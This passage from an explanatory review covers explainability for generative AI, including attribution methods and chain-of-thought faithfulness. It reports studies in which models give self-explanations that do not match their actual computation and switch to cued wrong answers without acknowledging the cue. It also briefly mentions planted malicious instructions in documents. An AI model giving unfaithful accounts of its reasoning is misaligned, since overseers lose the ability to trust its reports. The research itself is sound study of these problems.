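# Explainability for generative AI: why it is harder, why it matters more, and what explanations must now do

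## What changes when a model produces solutions instead of labels

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand why an AI system behaves as it does. Much of it developed around classifiers, models that take an input and return a label or a score, such as "spam", "tumour" or a credit risk of 0.7. Generative models, which came into everyday use after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, instead produce content such as text, code and images, and carry out long tasks. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, argued that this change makes explanations both more necessary and harder to produce. He also listed eight desiderata, or properties that explanations of generated content should have.

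A bank might screen loan applications with a classifier that takes in an applicant's income, debts and employment history and returns "accept" or "reject". If an application is rejected, a feature-importance explanation scores how much each input contributed to that result, and might show that existing debt counted most. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the label, such as £3,000 less debt. The bank can also show the applicant similar past applications and the labels they received. All three explain why the result was "reject" rather than "accept", and there is nothing else to ask about the output because there are only two possible labels.

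Now suppose the bank has a language model write the rejection letter. The applicant, or the employee who signs it, can ask why the letter cites debt and not a missed payment, why it apologises, why it leaves out the right to appeal, why it suggests applying again in six months and why it runs to a full page. These choices may have unrelated causes. The apology may come from a line in the bank's instructions, and the six months from similar letters in the model's training data. It is hard to explain the missing appeal notice with a method that works backwards from the words on the page, because the notice has no words there. Schneider raises such questions, including why a response contains some information and not other information, and found little work on them.

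One way to explain generated output is to pick a single property of it and turn the problem back into classification. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses a separate classifier to judge whether the output has a chosen characteristic, often an undesirable one. The method then looks for whatever in the prompt leads to that characteristic. A bank could use it to find out why its letters are rude, but would have to repeat the analysis to find out why they are long.

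### The information argument

Schneider measures the difference in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a label that can only be "accept" or "reject" carries at most one. A label chosen from a million categories carries about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Schneider estimates that generated texts and images typically contain thousands or millions of bits.

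A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, each pick can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 300-token letter can carry up to about 4,700 bits. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 25 million bits.

These numbers are upper bounds, because English is predictable and many of the letter's bits go on choices that nobody would ask about, such as "the" before "bank". The size of an output also doesn't show how hard its causes are to find. A network with a hundred million parameters may return a single bit, and XAI researchers spent years working on how to explain that bit. The argument does support a narrower claim, that someone can ask why the output wasn't different wherever it could have been, and that no explanation a person has time to read can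 answer all of those questions. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose which ones to answer. Schneider reaches the same conclusion, and his demands for interactive and selective explanations follow from it.

### Basic terms

XAI researchers call an explanation local when it concerns one input and its output, and global when it concerns the model's behaviour in general. Asking why this applicant got this letter calls for a local explanation, while asking whether the model writes more curtly to applicants with foreign names calls for a global one. Schneider adds two distinctions for generative models. Output scope is how much of an output the explanation covers, from one property, such as tone, to all of them. Interaction scope is whether the explanation covers a single input and output or a whole exchange, such as the six rounds in which an employee and a model revised the letter.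 He found no existing technique designed to explain whole exchanges.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how understandable and convincing it is to its audience. An explanation can easily have one without the other. The letter's sentence about debt reads well and may satisfy the applicant, but if the classifier relied mainly on the applicant's postcode, the sentence is plausible and unfaithful. A complete printout of the arithmetic inside the network would be faithful but useless to the applicant. Generative models add to the difficulty because they can explain their own output, and these self-explanations are fluent whether or not they are faithful.

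How much anyone can find out also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, a researcher sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access, as Schneider uses the term, extends to the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the numbers the network computes for a particular input), the training data and the training procedure. Grey-box access covers the wide range in between, such as when a company releases its model's weights but keeps the training data to itself. Most of the techniques Schneider surveyed need white-box access, but the most widely used commercial models offer little more than black-box access.

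The related word "interpretability" is used in different ways. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives the traditional distinction. A model is interpretable when a person can follow its inner workings directly, as with a small decision tree. Explainability applies when the model is too complex for that and people need a secondary method to learn why it produced an output. No large language model is interpretable in the traditional sense. Somewhat confusingly, research that tries to reverse-engineer the internal parts of these models is called "mechanistic interpretability".

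### How generative models produce text and images

A language model writes one token at a time. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers mix information between positions in the text through a calculation called attention. For each position, the layer scores a "query" vector against the "key" vectors of the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors. Atakishiyev and colleagues write this in matrix form as Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query vector. After the last layer, the model has a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, which it converts into a probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). The system draws a token at random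 according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. When T is near zero, the system almost always picks the most probable token.

This procedure makes it harder to explain why a model produced a particular output. Once the letter begins with "Unfortunately", that word is part of the input for every later token, so the ninth sentence depends partly on the first, and the first may depend partly on random sampling. The same prompt can produce a letter with an appeal notice on one run and without it on the next. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) points out that slight changes in the prompt can also lead to very different outputs.

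*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review from the University of Jyväskylä, concludes that an explanation should account for the range of outputs a model could plausibly produce rather than justify a single one. This is good advice for developers. If 90 of 100 letters generated from the same prompt leave out the appeal notice, the cause is probably the prompt or the model. If only three do, the omission may be mostly due to chance. The advice is less useful to the applicant, who has received one letter and has to act on it.

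Diffusion models generate images from noise. During training, a program adds a little random noise to real images at each of many steps until only noise remains. In the common version that Schneider describes, the rule for step t is q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(√(1−βₜ)·xₜ₋₁, βₜI), which means that the program shrinks the previous image slightly and adds normally distributed noise with variance βₜ. A neural network learns to reverse these steps. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, while a numerical encoding of the user's text steers the result towards a matching image. The whole picture takes shape at once, so there is no sequence of words to trace back through. Someone who asks why the bank manager in the picture is a man is asking about a property that belongs to thousands of pixels and emerged over many steps.

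### Schneider's three lists

Schneider gives eight reasons explainability matters more for generative AI, and several concern what people do with the output. Users want to adjust it to their own preferences, which blurs the line between user and developer. They also need to verify it, because models hallucinate, producing false statements in fluent prose. Users now include schoolchildren and other vulnerable groups, and people turn to these models for help with education, medical questions and psychological distress. Because a model accepts almost any text or image, it is hard to anticipate all its uses.

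His remaining reasons have more to do with oversight. Automatic tests capture little of the quality of a summary, for example, so people have to understand a model better to anticipate its shortcomings. Generative models also allow new forms of attack and abuse. And it is difficult to say who is accountable for harm, because data suppliers, the developer of the original model, the company that adapts it and the user who prompts it all contribute to an output.

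He then gives eight reasons why explanation is harder:

- Outsiders lack access to the internals and training data of leading commercial models.
- Outputs often come out of several rounds of interaction.
- Models have hundreds of billions of parameters, pass through several stages of training and work together with tools such as search engines.
- The outputs are complex, as the bit counts show.
- Where researchers have no benchmark for a task, they have trouble testing explanations of it as well.
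- Users differ widely in age, knowledge and needs.
- An explanation can itself be biased or offensive.
- Self-explanations suffer from the same hallucinations and reasoning errors as the answers they accompany.

The people affected are even more varied than the users. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw attention to indirect stakeholders, such as patients whose physician uses a language model to take notes. The loan applicant is also an indirect stakeholder and, unlike the bank employee, cannot ask the model for another version of a letter they dislike.

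Schneider argues more convincingly that explanation is difficult than that it is important. Wide reach and high stakes are reasons to want a model to be right, but better testing or a second opinion might help with that as much as an explanation would. Results from the older field also give some reason for caution. Schneider cites a 2023 comparison by Silva and colleagues of how explanation methods affect people who work with AI agents. The best method (counterfactuals) and the worst (a bare probability) differed in score by only 20%.

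From these reasons he derives eight desiderata, which he describes as "novel and emerging". By his own account, most of them have older roots.

| Desideratum | What it requires | New or older? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | The explanation helps people check whether the output is correct, without too much effort | Recent as a demand on explanations; researchers were discussing unverifiable model output by 2020 |
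| Lineage | It records which data, models and organisations contributed to the output | Tracing outputs to data is older; asking who supplied the data or model is a new emphasis |
| Interactivity and personalization | People can ask for the explanation they need | Older; matters more now that there are so many possible questions |
| Dynamic explanations | The method itself selects which properties to explain, depending on the output and the purpose | New |
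| Costs | Providers take account of the expense of explanations and of the value that rivals could extract from them | The expense is an older concern; the leak of value is new |
| Alignment criteria | The explanation is helpful, honest and harmless | The first two overlap with plausibility and faithfulness; harmlessness had received little attention |
| Security | It does not help anyone attack or exploit the system or its users | Emerging |
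| Uncertainty | It conveys how confident people can be in the output | Older; more pressing now that wrong answers read as well as right ones |

Dynamic explanation has the best claim to be new, since a method explaining a one-bit output cannot choose which property to explain. The older desiderata, chiefly faithfulness and plausibility, still apply alongside these eight. Another of the older ones, completeness, requires an explanation to contain every relevant factor, which becomes less feasible as outputs, models and training sets grow. Some of the new demands also conflict. An explanation detailed enough for a customer to check a price offer may show the customer how to get a better offer from the model. Schneider notes that such openness can be abused, but does not rank his demands or work out how to trade them off.

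How reliable the lists are depends on how Schneider compiled them. His survey in *Artificial Intelligence Review* is mainly a narrative review, which argues from a reading of the literature and does not aim to count or score studies. He searched Google Scholar between 15 February and 15 March 2024, mostly for existing surveys, and then followed citations backwards and forwards. He preferred peer-reviewed work but included preprints that passed his own quality check, and he was more lenient with new work on generative AI than with older papers. He describes the reasons as a synthesis of existing work and "a creative combination" of known properties of generative AI and earlier desiderata. The survey concentrates on text and images and omits most of the literature on how to evaluate explanations and how people use them.

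The eight desiderata are therefore proposals, well argued but not yet tested on users. A later review from Jyväskylä, *Explainable Generative AI*, searched more systematically and kept 63 of the 261 articles it found (18 reviews and 45 primary studies). It still found fragmented approaches and no standard way to evaluate an explanation.

### What has aged since 2024

Schneider wrote about models that reasoned poorly, and a person can take in most of his example outputs quickly, such as a sentence with a positive tone or a picture of a snowy landscape. The models of late 2026 no longer reason poorly, and much of their output takes longer to understand.

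The best-known measure of the change comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a one-half chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records their times, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements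 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

As METR explains, a time horizon is the time a person would need to do a task, and the model is usually several times faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than ordinary work. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project.

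Measurements on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Models are also weak at judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, an agent that completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on its own is very different from the systems Schneider had in mind, so even the lower estimates cast doubt on his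 premises.

Longer work makes the problem of complex outputs worse, because the person who asked for it may never read all of it. In an extreme case from mathematics, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that after Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody needs an explanation to find out whether it is correct. For proofs of this kind, the need to verify, one of Schneider's main reasons for wanting explanations, is therefore a weaker reason. But a mathematician who wants to know why the hypothesis is true still has to work through 76,000 lines.

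Most generated content has no such checker. A program can compare the debt in the rejection letter with the figure in the applicant's file, but it cannot determine whether the letter gives the real reason for the decision or whether the apology was a good idea. Ziems and colleagues list the complexity of AI outputs among the problems that have persisted as models have improved.

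## Tracing a long output back to the prompt

Attribution means estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the output. This is easy to set up for a classifier that scores loan applicants, because we can change an applicant's debt and measure how much the score changes. When a generative model writes a rejection letter, the output isn't a number, so someone first has to decide what about the letter to measure.

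Most attribution methods for generated content therefore work in four steps. First, the user picks something to explain, such as a word, a sentence or the tone. Second, the method turns it into a number. Third, it removes or changes parts of the prompt and records how the number changes. Fourth, it divides the credit among those parts. The last two steps come almost unchanged from older tools for explaining classifiers, such as LIME and SHAP. Most of the new difficulties come from the first two.

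### Choosing what to measure

Output scope ranges from what Schneider calls a "focused" explanation, which covers one attribute, to a "holistic" one, which covers all of them. An employee wants a focused explanation if she asks why the letter mentions debt, and a holistic one if she asks where the whole letter came from.

The obvious measure for a piece of text is its probability. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To measure the effect of changing the prompt, a program places the original output after the new prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to it. The model doesn't generate a new output, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

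*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for services that return only text, without probabilities. The model writes a new output from a changed prompt, and a "scalarizer", the paper's term for any function that turns text into a number, compares it with the original output. One scalarizer measures the similarity between numerical encodings of the two outputs. Another uses a second language model to estimate how likely the original output would be as a continuation of the new one, and a third estimates whether one output logically implies the other. In tests on summarization and question answering, some of these text-only scalarizers produced explanations very similar to those based on log-probabilities. However, human judges found some methods more faithful than others that had scored similarly in automatic tests.

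For a property such as tone, the number can be a classifier's score, averaged over several letters if the model samples at random.

The choice of number can change the explanation completely. Suppose the prompt includes the instruction "use British spelling". Removing it would make the exact original letter much less probable, because the model would be more likely to write "apologize" than "apologise". It would barely change a measure of similarity in meaning, and it wouldn't change a rudeness score at all. The instruction therefore gets a lot of credit, very little or none, depending on the number chosen, and all three results are correct.

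### Dividing the credit

Now suppose the bank's prompt contains three instructions: keep the letter to three sentences (A), make clear that the decision is final (B) and use British spelling (C). The letters often sound harsh, and the bank wants to know which instruction is responsible. It runs the model with every combination of instructions and records v, the probability that a classifier judges the tone to be negative:

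- v(none) = 0, v(A) = 0.1, v(B) = 0.3, v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = 0.8, v(AC) = 0.1, v(BC) = 0.3, v(ABC) = 0.8

A short letter is fine and a firm letter is mostly fine, but a short, firm letter sounds harsh. The standard way to divide the 0.8 is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on sharing the gains of cooperation. For n parts, the credit of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

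where the sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't include i. The second bracket is how much i adds when it joins S. The first is a weight, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains it as the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore what a part adds on average if the parts arrive one at a time in random order. With three instructions there are six orders:

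| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.5** | **0** |

*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to credit language models working in a team, lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies together. The credits add up to the total, which is 0.8 here. Interchangeable parts get equal credit. A part that never changes anything, like the spelling instruction, gets no credit. When two games are added together, their credits are added too.

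A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes each part from the full prompt and records the drop. It scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.7, which add up to 1.2, more than their total effect. This happens because the two instructions have a joint effect of 0.4 on top of what each does alone, and leave-one-out counts it twice. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between them.

This division is fair, but it is a poor guide to what the bank should do. An employee who reads that A has a credit of 0.3 would expect the probability of a harsh letter to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 if she drops the length limit, but it falls to 0.3. To fix the prompt, she needs to know that the harshness comes mainly from a combination, which three separate credits cannot show.

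The log-probability of a letter is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so under the fourth axiom, a prompt part's credit for the whole letter is the sum of its credits for the individual tokens. In a holistic explanation, an instruction that makes the apology much more likely and the sentence about debt much less likely could therefore get a total near zero, and someone who sees only that total would conclude that the instruction did nothing.

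### Finding the source of a statement

Calculating the exact Shapley value requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n parts, which is eight for three instructions and about a million for 20. In practice, researchers estimate credit from a small sample of combinations.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for documents that a user gives to a model along with a question. Their method takes the documents, the question, the model's response and the particular statement that the user wants to trace. It then works as follows:

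1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, with each possible selection equally likely.
3. Compute the probability p that the model would still write the same statement, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), known as the logit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its attribution score.

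The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the language model that is accurate only for this statement and these documents. It uses the logit because a straight line fitted to raw probabilities can go below 0 or above 1. A least-squares fit to the eight raw probabilities in the bank's example gives weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0, the same as the Shapley credits, but it predicts a probability of −0.1 for a prompt with no instructions.

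To fit the surrogate, the researchers use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this suits the task because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage, and LASSO can then find them with fewer trials than there are sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. A linear surrogate works well in such a case, but it would work less well for the bank's instructions, whose joint effect is much larger than the sum.

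Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights did nearly as well with Llama but badly with Phi, so they are not a dependable shortcut. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases.

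A source can influence a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence about 2019 as being about 2020, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, while a method that looks for supporting evidence might find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. For the rejection letter, contributive attribution could show that the sentence about debt came from page two of the applicant's file, but not whether page two was correct.

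The method doesn't need access to weights or activations, but it needs the probability the model assigns to a chosen text, which a text-only service doesn't give.

### Why this word and not that one

Asking why a model wrote a particular word often gets an uninformative answer. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Standard methods tend to give most of the credit to "from", the last word of the prompt. "From" matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also meet that requirement.

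Their solution is to ask why the model chose "barking" over a specific alternative, which they call the foil. When the foil is "crying", the important word is "dog". When it is "walking", the important word is "stop", presumably because people are more likely to want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

The only change is that the method now explains the model's output for the target minus its output for the foil. These outputs can be the raw scores z that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. In that case, the term that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels out, which leaves log(p_target / p_foil) = (z_target − z_foil) / T, where T is the temperature. The method then explains the odds between the two words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

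Yin and Neubig apply this to existing ways of scoring input words. One blanks out each input word and records how the difference between the model's scores for the two output words changes, so it requires both scores. The others use gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes to each input word and require access to the model's internals. A later method, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), instead traces how much each input token adds to the difference as the model computes it.

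Grammar is a good test of explanations because linguists know which word determines the right answer. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive explanations identified the deciding word more reliably than ordinary ones, which were not always better than random scores.

The benefit for people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning made a total of 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, about 63% to 64% with ordinary explanations and about 65% with contrastive ones. On the examples where GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, contrastive explanations only raised their accuracy from 48% to 52%, where chance is 50%. These were specialists looking at single words from a model that is now very old, so the study gives little evidence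 about whether an applicant could use such an explanation of a letter.

Contrast offers a way to explain an omission, but only if the employee notices it. She could write the sentence she expected, "You have the right to appeal", and measure how each instruction changes its probability at the point where it should have appeared.

### Explaining a tone

A letter's tone depends on the whole text, and two letters can have the same tone without a sentence in common. The method in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* therefore generates new letters for every change to the prompt and scores them with a classifier. It needs only black-box access to the language model. The user supplies the prompt, the classifier, a way to combine the scores of several outputs, and a threshold.

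The program first generates a batch of outputs from the full prompt and stops if their combined score is below the threshold. Otherwise it replaces each word or sentence in turn with underscores, generating a new batch each time. If replacing one part alone brings the score below the threshold, that part counts as an explanation. The program then tries combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, until it has found enough explanations or run out of time. Each explanation is minimal, meaning that replacing only some of its parts would not have brought the score below the threshold.

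This avoids one weakness of the Shapley value, because it can show that two parts matter together. In a test on story prompts, the explanations contained a little over two sentences on average. One prompt was a mock argument about the right to own a dog, and the model OLMo wrote stories from it that were almost as negative as the scale allowed. Masking two sentences together, both about what is "immoral", reduced the score to zero.

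The explanation depends heavily on the threshold, however. If the bank wants the probability of a harsh letter to be below 0.5, A and B are separate explanations, since removing either is enough. With a threshold of 0.2, the only explanation is B. With a threshold of 0.05, it is A and B together. The model behaves identically in all three cases. A bank that tolerates occasional harsh letters will get a different explanation of the same prompt from one that doesn't, which is reasonable as long as each explanation comes with its threshold.

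Random sampling causes more trouble. When the researchers asked GPT-2 100 times for "a horrible short story about a dog", some of the stories were positive. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, but many stories were still negative. For rare properties, even 100 outputs may be too few. In the study of toxic text, the threshold was 5 in 100, and one prompt had produced 6 toxic outputs in 100. If its true rate is 6%, a new batch of 100 will contain fewer than five toxic outputs about 28% of the time, even if masking a word has no effect. Masking the words that the program listed for that prompt, though, lowered the count to 0 or 1.

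Some results are hard to interpret even when they are unlikely to be due to chance. OLMo continued the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" with a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, which makes sense, but masking "to" reduced it to 1. OLMo is a small model, and a row of underscores in a headline may have changed what it wrote regardless of which word they replaced.

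The words seem to matter beyond the headlines where the program found them. The researchers took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they were used, and looked for new headlines full of them. OLMo's articles leaned right for 49.8% of these headlines, against 38.3% for headlines chosen at random. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4%. The benefit of using the explanations was much less clear for stories. Paraphrasing the sentences they named reduced the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31.

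Randomness also weakens the Shapley axioms. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that a prompt part with no effect can still receive credit, because the model's output may differ by chance when that part is removed. Storing the output for each combination of parts and reusing it makes the axioms hold again, but only for that set of outputs, and a second set might give different credits. To learn how each part of its prompt usually affects the letter, the bank has to average the credits over many letters.

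*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a thesis from the University of Hull, presents a method that needs no classifier. It creates many altered versions of a prompt and measures how far the outputs for each version differ from the outputs for the original. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. The method then fits a linear surrogate that predicts this shift from the words present in each version, giving more weight to versions closer to the original prompt. The size of each word's coefficient is its importance. Like prompt counterfactuals, the method needs only black-box access.

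The thesis applies this to language models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5, and to programs that edit pictures from written instructions. Given altered versions of the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editor Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snow for those that kept the word "snowing" and none for those that didn't. The thesis reports that the explanations were robust and matched human judgement, but its tests on language models were small. It compares the consistency and fidelity of explanations across models on one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", and their stability on ten.

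Without a classifier, nobody has to name a property in advance, but a distance measures only how much the output changed. If the word "final" has a high score in the bank's prompt, the employee still has to read the letters to find out whether the word made them ruder, shorter or clearer.

### Which words shaped which part of a picture

Explaining a picture by changing the prompt is harder when the model creates the picture from scratch. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu et al., 2022) reports that even minor changes to the prompt made the image generator Stable Diffusion produce significantly different pictures, so there was no fixed image whose parts could be compared. Instruction-based editors may be easier to study because they start from an existing picture.

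Tang and colleagues instead looked inside the model, which requires white-box access. As Stable Diffusion removes noise from a picture, its cross-attention layers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each word of the prompt at each location. The score controls how much the word contributes there. Their method, DAAM, records these scores, enlarges the coarser grids to the size of the picture, and adds them up over all layers, attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and denoising steps to produce a heat map for each word. To get a sharp outline, DAAM keeps only the pixels whose value is at least a set fraction of the map's maximum, and 0.4 worked best.

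The researchers outlined the objects in generated pictures by hand and compared these outlines with DAAM's. They measured the match by intersection over union, the area both outlines cover divided by the area at least one covers. On realistic prompts with common objects, DAAM scored 64.8 out of 100. Marking the whole picture scored 20.4, and the best program trained to outline such objects scored 84.0. Human raters also judged maps for verbs, adjectives and other kinds of words, giving average scores between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5.

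These tests show that the map for "monkey" covers the monkey, but not that the word caused those pixels to look as they do. The researchers say the human ratings were meant to show plausibility. Their experiments with adjectives come closer to a causal test. In a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When they kept the layout fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed turned wooden too.

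The maps also help to diagnose errors. When asked for two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, Stable Diffusion often drew only one, and the heat maps for such pairs overlapped about twice as much as those for unrelated objects. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt about a mouse and other office objects, for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. A map from the 30 attention heads most relevant to animals covered only the animal, and one from the heads most relevant to electronics covered only the device. On pictures of ten kinds of animal, selecting heads by relevance raised the overlap score slightly, from 75.4 to 77.7. Park and colleagues tested only one old version of Stable Diffusion. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion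 Models* (2026) adds a tool for comparing the maps step by step as the picture forms, which can show two words competing for the same area.

All these maps show where a word had its effect. If a user asks why the bank manager in a picture is a man, the map for "manager" will highlight the figure but won't explain its gender. Explaining that would require many pictures from the same prompt and a comparison with other prompts.

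### Letting the method choose the question

Most of these methods require a person to choose what to explain. The bank finds out why its letters are harsh because someone suspected that they were. If nobody has noticed that the appeal notice is missing, nobody will name it as a foil or build a classifier for it. SMILE and DAAM don't require this choice, but they produce the same kind of result for every output, a score or a map for each word. The user still has to find what is interesting.

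Schneider calls such explanations static, as opposed to dynamic ones, which cover different properties for different outputs. In his example of two generated pictures, one explanation might be that the model showed a moving red car to make the picture more vivid, and the other might be that it chose a snowy landscape because the prompt contained the word "bright". Only the second explanation names a cause in the prompt.

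A method needs a goal to make such a choice. Schneider suggests that it could look for the explanation that most satisfies the reader, the most surprising properties of the output, or the properties that will most affect the output's audience. These goals can lead to very different choices. Surprise is the easiest to calculate, because a property with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A property found in 3 of 100 letters from the same prompt scores about 5 bits, and one found in 90 scores about 0.15. If 90 letters leave out the right to appeal, a method that looks for surprising properties will pass over the omission. A method that looks for effects on the reader should rank it near the top, but it would need the information that applicants have a right to appeal and that a letter ought to mention it.

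A program could check each letter against a long list of properties and then use prompt counterfactuals to explain whichever one scored highest. The employee would not have to think of the right question, but someone would still have to write the list. Asking the language model itself is more flexible, since it can comment on anything in the letter, including what it left out. Schneider uses these self-explanations as his example of how explanations can be dynamic. However, they may be unfaithful.

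## What a model says about its own reasons and confidence

A bank employee can ask the language model why its rejection letter leaves out the right to appeal. The model might reply that its instructions allowed only three sentences, and that the decision and the reason for it filled them. A credit classifier could not answer questions about its output this way. The reply sounds sensible and may be true, but the model generated it the same way it wrote the letter, one token after another, and nothing in that process checks the reply against how the letter was produced.

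Models give reasons either before or after they answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long ones. A justification comes after the answer, usually because someone asked for it. A chain of thought can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but a justification can't because the answer has already been written.

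Neither necessarily describes the computation behind the answer. The model runs through all its layers to produce each token, and those layers can do work that never appears in the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, where you carry the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

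A model's activations also differ between solving a problem and justifying a given answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), seven open models were each asked to solve maths problems and, separately, to justify a correct answer they were given. Both texts ended in the same answer, but probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's activations, could distinguish them in all seven models.

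A faithful explanation can leave out some calculations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the answer depend on the stated steps and that those steps include every critical cause. They are less strict about requiring sound reasoning, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to show its flaws. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's reasoning, for example to diagnose errors or argue that a system was safe. Of the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

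### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness pushes a model towards an answer and then checks whether its reasoning mentions the push. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
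3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the cue's answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the cue.

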